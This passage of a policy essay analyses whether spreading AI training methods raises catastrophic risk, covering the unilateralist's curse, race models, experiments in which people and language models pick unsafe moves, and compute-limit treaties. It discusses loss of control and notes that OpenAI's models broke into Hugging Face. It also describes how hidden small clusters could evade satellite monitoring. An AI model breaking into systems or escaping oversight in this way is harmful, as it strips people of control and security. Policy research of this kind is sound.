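Real people often don't make the correction at all. Auctions have a similar problem, the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder tends to be someone who overestimated the prize. *Cursed yet Satisfied Agents* (2021) cites evidence of it in sales of mineral rights and book rights, and in the hiring of baseball players. Bidders who overpay lose money and can learn to bid less next time, but a developer deciding whether to build the first system of its kind has no such experience to learn from.

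### Publishing a method and building a dangerous system

A gene drive is a technique for passing an altered gene to nearly all of an organism's offspring. Bostrom and colleagues note that one person acting alone could release an organism with a gene drive or publish instructions for making one. Similarly, a laboratory with a powerful training method can publish the method or use it to build a dangerous system.

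The model fits the decision to publish fairly well because any laboratory that knows the method can reveal it, nobody can take it back, and the effect is much the same whoever publishes. If ten laboratories know a harmful method and each has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking publication is good, there is an 82% chance that at least one publishes it. If one of them decides never to publish, the chance falls only to 79%. Restraint by one laboratory matters much more when few others know the method.

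However, the model assumes that laboratories care only about the common good, whereas they often publish to attract staff or keep secrets to stay ahead of rivals. In the 2013 version, Bostrom and colleagues note that self-interested agents may benefit from actions that harm others, and may also overestimate their own benefit. Voting is also difficult, because outsiders can't assess a secret method without learning it. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that those who know a secret could instead imagine how outsiders would vote if they understood it.

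The fit is worse for building a dangerous system. One developer is still enough to cause harm, and the harm may be irreversible. But the model assumes that an act has the same value whoever carries it out, whereas the argument for withholding recipes depends on some developers being more dangerous than others. A developer can also wrongly decide to build a system and be lucky. Its chance of a fatal error is better written as:

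p = chance of going ahead × chance that the system then fails catastrophically

A cautious developer can lower both numbers, by requiring stronger evidence before it starts and by testing more carefully afterwards. Competition may raise both.

Developers' misjudgements may also be correlated. If all developers rely on the same misleading safety test, adding more developers barely changes the chance that at least one goes ahead, though many may do so at once.

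### When acting alone has done good

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, cites people who acted against the wishes of their contemporaries and are now widely admired, such as Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. It argues that conformity, loyalty and punishment already discourage independent action, and that people who want to stop a project should point to specific harms instead of a general rule. The essay accepts that some areas, such as sharing weapons technology, call for particular caution. Its example of Stanislav Petrov also supports restraint, because the Soviet officer is famous for treating a warning of an American missile attack as a false alarm.

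Bostrom and colleagues concede much of this, writing that it is "not at all clear" that following their principle throughout history would have done more good than harm. The 2013 version says the principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Catholic Church, and calls this embarrassing for the argument. The 2016 version drops Galileo but discusses Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them presumably disagreed.

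"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" offers several explanations for why independent action seems to have worked well in the past. People may remember its successes better than its failures. Humanity may also have been lucky, having in effect made one large bet on science and innovation that paid off. Or people may have deferred too much to authority, in which case the curse helped by making them more likely to act independently. If it was luck, people should follow the principle of conformity now. If people still defer too much, removing the curse alone could make things worse.

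Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the model but thinks existing institutions often keep the problem under control. For example, a researcher who finds a promising drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials are meant to catch the dangers. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and names future AI as an example of all three.

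These explanations suggest different conclusions about publishing methods and building systems. Commercial secrecy already discourages leading companies from publishing their best methods, so a few laboratories that publish anyway may be correcting for too much caution. Companies have no similar commercial reason to avoid building more powerful systems, and if one makes a mistake in doing so, there may be no later stage at which someone else can catch it.

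## How added competitors change each developer's caution

A new developer can make a fatal error itself, and it may also make existing developers less careful, because each then has one more rival that could overtake it. Economists and philosophers study this second effect with race models, which are mathematical games in which developers choose between safety and speed.

### Trading safety for speed

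Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, described an early race model that later work still cites. In it, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest value of:

c − s

The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The other teams never finish, so their precautions make no difference. Adding teams therefore changes the risk only if it changes how careful the winner is, whereas in the formula for at least one fatal error, each added team is another chance of an accident.

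Two more numbers, µ and e, describe the race. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, so when µ is high, skill usually matters more than cutting corners. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, so when e is 1, it considers losing to a safe rival as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team could be in this position if it knew its staff and budget but not how hard the problem is. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. To find that level, consider a team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε.

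1. Its chance of winning rises by ε ÷ µ.
2. Winning is worth s to the team and losing is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se. The team's expected gain is ε × se ÷ µ.
3. Its AI is now more dangerous by ε. This matters only if the team would have won anyway, so the expected loss is ε ÷ n.
4. In equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing its own choice, the gain equals the loss. So se ÷ µ = 1 ÷ n, and s = µ ÷ (en).

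The risk of disaster is therefore:

1 − µ/(en)

If µ is at least en, every team chooses complete safety and the risk is zero. If µ and e are both 1, the risk is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. The risk rises because a team in a crowded race will probably lose, so it gives up little by making its own victory more dangerous, while the benefit of extra speed stays the same.

Publishing a training recipe could change µ and e as well as n. It would make the teams' capabilities more alike, which is similar to lowering µ and raises the risk. But Armstrong and colleagues list sharing discoveries among the ways to reduce enmity (e), which lowers the risk. If publication halved both µ and e, the two effects would cancel out and only the added teams would change the risk.

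### When more teams lower the risk

Adding teams can have the opposite effect if each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. A highly capable team then expects to win without reducing safety. In equilibrium, the most capable team always wins, and a team with capability x chooses a safety level of x ÷ (en − e + 1), or complete safety if x is at least en − e + 1.

The table works through an example in which e is 0.5 and µ is 6.

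| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Capability needed for complete safety | 1.5 | 3 |
| Chance that even the best team falls short of it | 6.3% | 3.1% |
| Average risk of disaster if the best team falls short | 33% | 17% |
| Overall risk of disaster | 2.1% | 0.5% |

Adding competitors still makes each team less careful. For example, a team with a capability of 2 takes no risks against one rival but does against four. However, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too, which is unlikely with five teams.

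The exception occurs only when µ is high. If µ is 1 in the same example, the risk rises from 56% with two teams to 72% with five, and under the formula, five teams are safer than two only when µ is above about 3.8. The exception also depends on teams not knowing their rivals' capabilities. If everyone's capability is public, the risk in the example rises from 8% to 19%. Leading AI companies can test one another's released models, so the exception probably doesn't describe them well.

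### A shared hazard and a commercial prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race through a "takeoff period", which begins with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses what share of its compute to devote to capability research, and always devotes 5% to safety. A catastrophe at any laboratory ruins them all. If no catastrophe occurs, one laboratory wins a commercial prize, and each month of head start improves a laboratory's odds of winning.

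Delay can reduce the danger by giving safety knowledge time to build up. A slower laboratory then reaches each capability level with better safeguards. Gan measures this with the "value of a month", V, the amount by which one more month of delay lowers the total hazard of the takeoff period. The discount rate, r, is the monthly cost of receiving income later. If a common rule slows every laboratory equally, the industry should accept another month of delay whenever V is at least r.

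A laboratory that slows down alone faces a worse bargain. Its rivals continue, so with N laboratories it removes only V ÷ N of the hazard. It still loses r, and it also loses κ(N − 1)π ÷ N through worse odds of winning the prize. Here κ measures how much a head start improves those odds, and π is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain. Multiplying both sides of the comparison by N gives the hurdle that V must reach before the laboratory accepts the delay:

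Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Gan's example has three laboratories, with r at 0.25% a month, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5. Their hurdle is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month, which is 33 times the hurdle under a common rule. Both terms in that sum increase as laboratories are added.

| Laboratories | Hurdle (% a month) | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period (months) | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
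| Two, racing | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three, racing | 8.3 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four, racing | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Five, racing | 12.5 | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

These probabilities illustrate a scenario and are not estimates of real risk. The result for three laboratories follows mostly from Gan's assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then assumed that racing laboratories spend half their compute on capability research, and chose κ to produce that behaviour. If racing at that speed carried a risk below about 12%, no value of κ would produce that behaviour.

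Gan proves that the hurdle rises with each added laboratory, so the direction of the effect is better supported than the numbers. But the proof assumes that the industry's total hazard at a given speed does not depend on the number of laboratories. The increase from 53% to 81% therefore comes entirely from laboratories racing harder.

Gan also considers the case where each added laboratory brings its own hazard. The hurdle then peaks at three laboratories and falls slightly, to about 8.0%, when a fourth joins. Each new laboratory adds a business that a catastrophe would destroy, so the prize becomes a smaller share of what is at stake, and individual laboratories may become more careful as others join. Total risk still rises with each addition in Gan's calculations, which run from one laboratory to five, because a catastrophe could start in more places.

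Safety requirements alone don't remove the incentive to race. If every laboratory had to spend 25% of its compute on safety, three racing laboratories would raise their research share from 50% to 75%, and the probability of catastrophe would fall only to about 54%. For this reason, Gan expects that the White House Accord, which audits safety but doesn't limit speed, won't slow the race.

### If every laboratory published everything

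The same model produces a serious argument against secrecy. Suppose every laboratory publishes all its capability findings as soon as it makes them. All the laboratories then work from one shared frontier and finish the takeoff period on the same date, which depends on their average research share, z. None can get ahead, so each wins the prize with probability 1/N whatever it does. Each laboratory's expected payoff is:

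e^(−H(z)) × e^(−rT(z)) × (B + Π/N)

The first factor is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, where H is the total hazard. The second discounts the payoff over the time, T, the laboratory must wait. The third is the value of the laboratory's own business, B, plus an equal chance of the prize, Π.

If one laboratory does slightly more research, the average z rises by 1/N of the increase. This raises the hazard and brings income forward, but leaves the third factor unchanged. The laboratory therefore compares the extra hazard with the benefit of earlier income. Both effects are multiplied by 1/N, so it cancels out, and the laboratory accepts another month of delay whenever V is at least r, the same condition as under a common rule.

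Full publication thus removes both reasons to race. A laboratory gains no lead from a discovery that its rivals receive at once. It must also account for all the danger its research creates, because every finding moves the whole industry forward. In the example with three laboratories, the average research share would fall from 50% to 0.06% and the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 6%, without a regulator limiting the pace of research. The hurdle no longer depends on the number of laboratories, so a newcomer that also published everything would not make the others less careful.

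Real publication falls well short of this. Even DeepSeek and Moonshot usually describe a model's training only after finishing it. A delay restores part of the contest for the prize. Google DeepMind's embargo on strategic papers lasts six months, and in Gan's example a lead of that length multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by about 1.6.

Competition also returns when laboratories keep research private. A laboratory that secretly withheld its best findings would still receive everyone else's, so each has a reason to break the sharing arrangement. Gan presents the result as a benchmark and doesn't claim that laboratories would keep sharing without enforcement.

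Foreign rivals are a third problem, because the proof covers only domestic laboratories. A foreign developer could read everything these laboratories publish, publish nothing itself and use its own discoveries to get ahead. The domestic laboratories would then have a reason to speed up again. Gan notes that limiting publication to domestic laboratories would require some way of keeping the findings from foreigners.

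The proof also assumes that all laboratories see the same danger. If they disagreed, the least worried one could determine how fast the shared frontier advances by adding research after the others had stopped. This problem resembles the unilateralist's curse, and it matters a great deal if published methods bring in less cautious developers.

The result supports an agreement under which everyone publishes, not one laboratory publishing alone. If a company released an older recipe while it and its rivals kept their current research private, the main effect in Gan's model could be adding a fourth competitor, which raises the hurdle from 8.3% to 10.6%. Partial openness could therefore be more dangerous than full openness or secrecy.

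### Dividing limited resources

In Gan's model, laboratories can't take compute away from safety. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), each firm chooses how to divide limited resources between speed and safety. The firms are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. When more firms share the same total resources, they put a larger proportion into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a disaster.

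The model also has a critical number of firms. When more firms than that compete, they continue to race even though the expected value of achieving AGI has turned from positive to negative for them. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well take part and hope to win.

Giving each firm more resources always speeds up AGI, but the effect on the risk of disaster depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the same critical number. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because some of them go into safety, but with many firms they make it more dangerous. A published method that saves compute is much like an increase in resources, so by this reasoning it could help a small group of developers be careful and make a crowded race more dangerous.

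A new competitor may also reduce the risk if it is cautious enough. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a public project that puts safety first can improve the outcome in some circumstances, partly because private firms become more careful in response. They also expect rivals to slow down when one firm credibly commits to slowing down.

Gan finds a weaker response. If one of three laboratories cuts its research share to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. If the cut is small, the rivals' response depends on the size of the prize, and they speed up if the prize is small enough.

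### Developers that respond to each other

In all three models, developers make one lasting choice. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can instead speed up, pause and resume at any time. Safety research advances at a steady speed, g, on a scale where a firm's maximum speed is 1. There is no danger until the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety. Each firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's capability rises.

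The outcome depends on the hazard the firms would face if both raced. In the table's examples, α is 2 and β is 1.

| Hazard of racing | Example with g = 0.5 | Example with g = 0.9 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Below 0.1 | Firms race, and lasting restraint fails |
| Between the two limits | 0.5 to 1 | 0.1 to 0.2 | Firms may race or keep pace with safety |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Above 0.2 | Firms can keep pace with safety, and constant racing is no longer an equilibrium |

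In the middle range, both firms would do better if they moved no faster than safety research, but neither can bring this about by slowing down on its own. Faster safety research makes restraint possible at a lower level of danger. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their internal progress.

Greater danger therefore encourages restraint in this model. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion for two players deciding when to deploy AGI. In Tan's model, a catastrophe harms both players equally, whoever causes it. When a player compares going first with going second, the harm is the same either way and cancels out. A worse catastrophe therefore doesn't deter either player, and it widens what Tan calls the "suicide region", the range of conditions in which players deploy AGI even though they expect to lose by it.

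The two models give different results because their assumptions about the rival differ. Tan assumes that the rival is already accelerating and that the winner takes almost everything, so waiting gives up the prize without preventing the catastrophe. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a rival may slow down in return, so restraint can make a firm safer. Tan contrasts these results with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players choose before the race begins and mutual restraint is stable if the danger outweighs the advantage of being first.

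*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, shows how doubts about a rival can destroy restraint. In its model, two firms advance until they decide to stop for good. If each can see the other stop and knows that the other is rational, neither goes beyond a certain level of danger. At that level, the last active firm would prefer to stop, so the other can stop first without fear of being overtaken. With more than two firms, the same reasoning applies to each firm in turn, back to the first to stop.

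If each firm suspects strongly enough that its rival would never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even when both firms are rational. A developer with a reputation for recklessness could therefore make careful developers race too, adding much more risk than its own chance of a fatal error. The same result suggests that newcomers are much less of a problem if they can show that they would stop.

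### Experiments with people and language models

Experiments can test whether real decisions follow these patterns. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a race for at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and paid more. Choosing Unsafe also increased the player's own risk of a setback if they won, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

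The researchers had predicted that players would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. Players' general willingness to take risks didn't predict their choices either.

The researchers also looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people and found that after a rival chose Unsafe, the odds that a player did the same were about 1.8 times as high. This fits models in which developers respond to each other and suggests that one reckless developer could make others less careful.

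The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player who was further behind was more likely to choose Unsafe, but the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. The effect seems to disappear for players who had just chosen Unsafe. The game also leaves out the shared catastrophe, since a setback harms only the player who took the risk. Every race had two players, so the experiment can't show what happens when more join.

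In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) ran the same race with language models and added versions for three, four and five players. In the first five rounds of the two-player game, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time, compared with 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Instructing a model to be more or less willing to take risks changed how often it chose Unsafe by 50 to 98 percentage points.

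The models were probably not weighing the risks. Another model, Qwen2.5-7B, was tested on its understanding of the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time.

Two models played the larger races. The table shows how often they chose Unsafe.

| Players | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 16.2% | 83.7% |
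| Four | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| Five | 21.9% | 84.0% |

Both models chose Unsafe most often with four players, so neither became steadily less careful as the group grew. Pham and colleagues warn that adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, so the differences may have nothing to do with the number of rivals.

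## How wider diffusion affects collective restraint and concentration of power

Developers could escape a race by agreeing to pause or accept a common limit. When training methods spread to more firms and governments, such an agreement becomes harder to reach and enforce. But this spread may also keep any single company or state from gaining power that nobody else can check.

### Why each added developer complicates an agreement

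In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, and one executive said such commitments made no sense while competitors were "blazing ahead" (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). The company argued that if one developer paused and others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*).

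Lawfare reports that Anthropic said in June it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. If a published training method brings another company near the frontier, that company must also slow down or pause to meet Anthropic's condition. Anthropic's six-week delay in November suggests that a developer can still slow down alone, at least briefly.

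If each developer independently has a 90% chance of accepting a pause, the chance that all of them accept is 73% with three developers and 35% with ten. Checking compliance also becomes more work, because if every developer inspected every other, three developers would form 3 pairs and ten would form 45, though a shared inspectorate would need to visit only ten companies. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* points out that developers have no way to confirm that rivals have stopped, no agreed threshold for a pause and no body with the standing to call one.

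A developer's refusal to pause does the most damage when that developer could overtake the others. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that either pause or race towards superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if they race. If both states consider a catastrophe bad enough, both pause. But in one range of conditions, the leader prefers to pause while the trailing state keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake. Roussel and colleagues limit the model to two players because computing power and talent are concentrated, but published training methods make that assumption less safe.

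A government can bind every company in its territory, so more companies don't always mean more parties to a treaty. Another American or Chinese developer would add data centres to inspect and perhaps another lobbyist against limits, but a capable developer in a third country would add a government that has to consent. Barnett thinks an agreement could currently rest on the United States and China, with each bringing in its allies, but that this would become harder if AI development spread to more countries.

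### A regime of compute limits

Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that favours an eventual halt to frontier AI. *The Closing Window* examines whether governments could still stop dangerous AI development if they later decided to. Under the regime it considers, states could inspect one another to check compliance.

- Governments ban training runs above a set amount of compute.
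- Owners move all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres.
- Monitoring equipment checks that nobody uses those chips for banned training.
- Governments track new chips from the factory, so that only monitored data centres receive them.
- Governments restrict research that would undermine the limits, such as work on more capable general models or on training across many sites.

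People could keep using existing models, which keeps the economic cost down. The plan follows *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a third of what DeepSeek used for V3. It also requires approval for runs above 10²² FLOP and monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

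The draft also directly restricts the publication of training methods. An international body could prohibit research that greatly improves general-purpose training or sharply cuts the compute it needs. States would then have to prevent that research and could not fund, teach or publish it. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal if it did not advance general capabilities. As a precedent, the draft cites American nuclear weapons law, which has treated information about making the weapons as secret by default since 1946.

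### How the limits would erode

A compute limit protects people only while dangerous models need more compute than the limit allows. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train today. The requirement will drop below 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over six years if it falls by a factor of 3 each year, or in about three years if it falls by a factor of 10 each year. Governments could lower the limit, but they would then have to monitor smaller clusters. Barnett expects this approach to fail by the time someone can train a dangerous model on a single consumer graphics chip.

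Barnett thinks governments would need some research restrictions if they wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months. These restrictions are hard to enforce because researchers can move to countries that don't cooperate, and a state may refuse to let inspectors into a classified research programme. Even a state with no such programme would have trouble proving that it had none.

Barnett also rates how hard each development would be to reverse.

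| Rating | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | More efficient training methods; new approaches to AI, or models that become dangerous when run for longer; training a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing one; releasing a model that can operate without people |
| Difficult to reverse | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of chip production; better distributed training; failed research restrictions; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
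| Reversible | Ways to defeat chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; states' refusal to accept inspections; weak deterrence |

These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but they give a specific reason why withholding training recipes is urgent. Nobody can withdraw a training method once many people know it, whereas a government that refuses inspections can later change its mind.

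Training a dangerous model is in the top row because its developer could not prove that it had deleted every copy. The weights of the largest open models fit into about one terabyte, and an ordinary training run stores many copies on different machines. Without that proof, governments would have to watch every cluster that could run the model, including very small ones.

### Counting researchers and data centres

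Restraint is easier if few people can advance the frontier. The draft treaty estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and reports a common belief that only a few hundred are critical. It extrapolates the first figure from the contributor lists in six reports, including those for GPT-5, Gemini 1.5 and DeepSeek-V3, which name 2,708 people in total. Companies such as Anthropic and xAI publish no comparable lists. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

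A government might keep track of a few hundred people, or even 5,000, through interviews and checks on where they work. Tracking 70,000 that way would be far more intrusive. A detailed training recipe lets more of that larger group contribute to a secret project. If AI systems could do the research themselves, the number of people would matter much less.

Large data centres are also few enough to inspect. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, enough to run about 10,000 H100 chips. Between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, and smaller sites are also harder to recognise.

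| H100s | What a satellite could see | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for a building of that size | 3 days |
| 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket | 1 month |
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 10 months |

In one test, a classifier using satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but deliberately hiding a site would make it harder to find. A site that looks like a supermarket could therefore break the treaty's limit within a month.

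The regime therefore depends heavily on knowing who already has the chips. Of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips in Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that about a million would remain unaccounted for after further tracing. New chips are much easier to track, because TSMC makes nearly all the advanced ones and three companies make the memory they need.

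Restraint at today's frontier still looks technically feasible, since a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 10,000 hidden H100s would take almost ten months. It becomes much less feasible as better methods let developers reach dangerous capability with 1,000 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten leave out legal and political obstacles, which might stop an agreement before technical ones do.

### Concentrated control as a cost of secrecy

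If training methods stay secret, fewer organisations will control the most capable systems. A company with no close rival could charge high prices, ignore critics or press its government for favourable laws. A government with the only advanced AI could use it for surveillance or to dominate other countries. Having several capable developers can limit this power, because customers, staff and governments can turn to a competitor.

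Some proposals for safer development would deliberately concentrate control. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a partnership between companies and allied governments, led by the United States, that could take over most frontier training. The paper acknowledges that this would concentrate power further, "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one".

Even people who expect AI to escape human control don't necessarily favour concentrating its development in one project. Barnett and Scher rate a single American project as low-risk for misuse but high-risk for loss of control, war and "lock-in", their term for lasting harmful conditions such as a stable global dictatorship. They rate lightly regulated competition as high-risk for misuse and loss of control, but medium-risk for war and lock-in. They prefer an international halt, though they rate its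 lock-in risk as medium too.

Withholding a training method concentrates power less than a legal monopoly does, because rivals are still free to rediscover it. The number of developers is also a poor guide to who can check whom, since ten companies that answer to the same government may do little to limit its power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that neither concentration nor diffusion is safe in itself, because the result depends on accountability and on whether people can contest decisions.

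Decentralised training could make power less concentrated but collective restraint harder. Kryś and colleagues think collectively owned models could protect people from dependence on a few companies. But without a central coordinator, a government might have no one it could order to shut a model down.

### Toner's case for adaptation

Critics of nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, would rather prepare society for the technology's spread. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) notes that controlling which systems people build becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and so argues for reducing the harm that a given level of diffusion would cause. Barnett sees the same trend as a reason to act before control becomes impossible.

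In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner distinguishes a policy aimed at the frontier from one aimed at a fixed capability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. A fixed capability is harder to restrict because it keeps getting cheaper. Toner compares this to a world where a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium. Inspectors could begin by watching enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

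Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During that time, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and help power companies improve their computer security. Toner supports keeping new frontier models private for months or years to lengthen the buffer, but opposes trying to prevent their spread indefinitely. By this reasoning, a company that delayed publishing a training recipe would do some good if others used the time to prepare.

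Toner limits the argument to misuse. People have long experience adapting to the misuse of powerful tools but none dealing with machines more capable than themselves, and Toner is much less confident that adaptation would help with such machines. Toner also supports some measures aimed at the frontier, including chip export controls. The essay is therefore good evidence against a permanent ban on spreading dangerous capabilities to criminals, but weak evidence against withholding training methods to keep a developer from making a fatal error.

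### Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nonproliferation is infeasible because many organisations already share their code, data and training methods, and because states and rich companies can easily afford to train models. Restrictions would therefore have to become harsher as training costs fell.

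They also think nonproliferation would make society more fragile. If thousands of products depended on the same model, an attacker who found one flaw could exploit all of them, much as computer worms exploited flaws in Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. If only a few companies knew how to build the best models, only their staff would have the deep access needed for safety research. A policy that relied on keeping models scarce would also leave people exposed when somebody leaked the weights or a safety technique failed.

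Narayanan and Kapoor want most defences outside the model, in places such as email filters, laboratories that sell DNA and power grid software. Wide access helps because defenders can test their systems with the tools that attackers will use. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), they point to programs that find software flaws automatically. These programs have long outperformed unaided people and are freely available, yet they became a standard defensive tool.

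The later essay estimates that nonproliferation can delay the spread of a capability by only a few months, and warns that enforcing it for longer could require government approval for each model or limits on researchers' travel. It also concedes that governments have invested too little in resilience and that restricting access to advanced AI may help in the short run.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objections about freedom apply more to government restrictions than to a company that keeps its own training methods secret, while their objections about shared flaws and lost research access apply to both. However, *AI as Normal Technology* calls catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks it discusses. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that encouraging competition and open models could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They cautiously recommend encouraging both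 for now, but want policymakers to be ready to change course.

### Replies to the case for resilience

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that defences designed for ordinary attackers would fail against systems far more capable than people. It compares these defences to a good password, which stops most criminals but not a determined national intelligence agency. An agency facing such a rival also has to make sure its own staff are loyal, and the reply argues that developers will similarly have to make sure AI systems do not want to cause harm.

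The reply also argues that a risk shouldn't be given low priority because it is speculative. In early March 2020, predictions of a global COVID-19 pandemic still depended on unproven assumptions, but waiting for proof would have been a mistake. This is a fair argument against ignoring a risk, but it doesn't show that loss of control is likely.

Defence may also fail against people. Barnett and Scher doubt that faster defensive technology is enough, because biological weapons seem much easier to use than to defend against. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that attackers still need to obtain materials and equipment, which governments can control. In both cases, the time available to prepare matters. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that developers might have to slow down to give society time to "harden", according to Axios' *AI labs face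 prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A pause and a resilience programme can therefore support each other.

The main disagreement is over whether people could survive the first serious AI failure and learn from it. If they could, more developers bring more testing and better defences, but each additional developer is much harder to justify if the failure could be permanent, because the world may never get to use those lessons. Someone who fears a lasting dictatorship as much as an AI catastrophe may still accept some added accident risk to keep power divided.

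### Weighing accidents against unchecked power

Suppose three developers each have a 1% chance of a fatal error, and a fourth would make it less likely that any one of them gains unchecked power. The newcomer reduces the expected harm if:

fall in the chance of unchecked power × harm of unchecked power > rise in the chance of a fatal error × harm of a fatal error

If a newcomer has a 2% chance of making a fatal error, its entry raises the overall chance of one from 3.0% to 4.9%, or by 1.9 percentage points. If its entry also cuts the chance of unchecked power from 10% to 6%, the added harm equals the benefit when unchecked power is about half as bad as a fatal error (1.9 ÷ 4). If unchecked power is worse than that, the newcomer's entry reduces total expected harm.

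The table shows how bad unchecked power would have to be, as a multiple of the harm from a fatal error, for other newcomers to be worthwhile. The percentages are invented, and the calculation ignores the small chance that both disasters happen.

| Newcomer's chance of a fatal error | Cuts the chance of unchecked power by 4 points | Cuts it by 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| 2% | 0.49 | 1.9 |
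| 10% | 2.4 | 9.7 |

A careful newcomer that really limits the leaders' power is easy to justify, but a careless one that barely limits it would be worthwhile only if unchecked power were almost ten times as bad as a fatal error. If society's defences could contain half of all such errors, every figure in the table would fall by about half.

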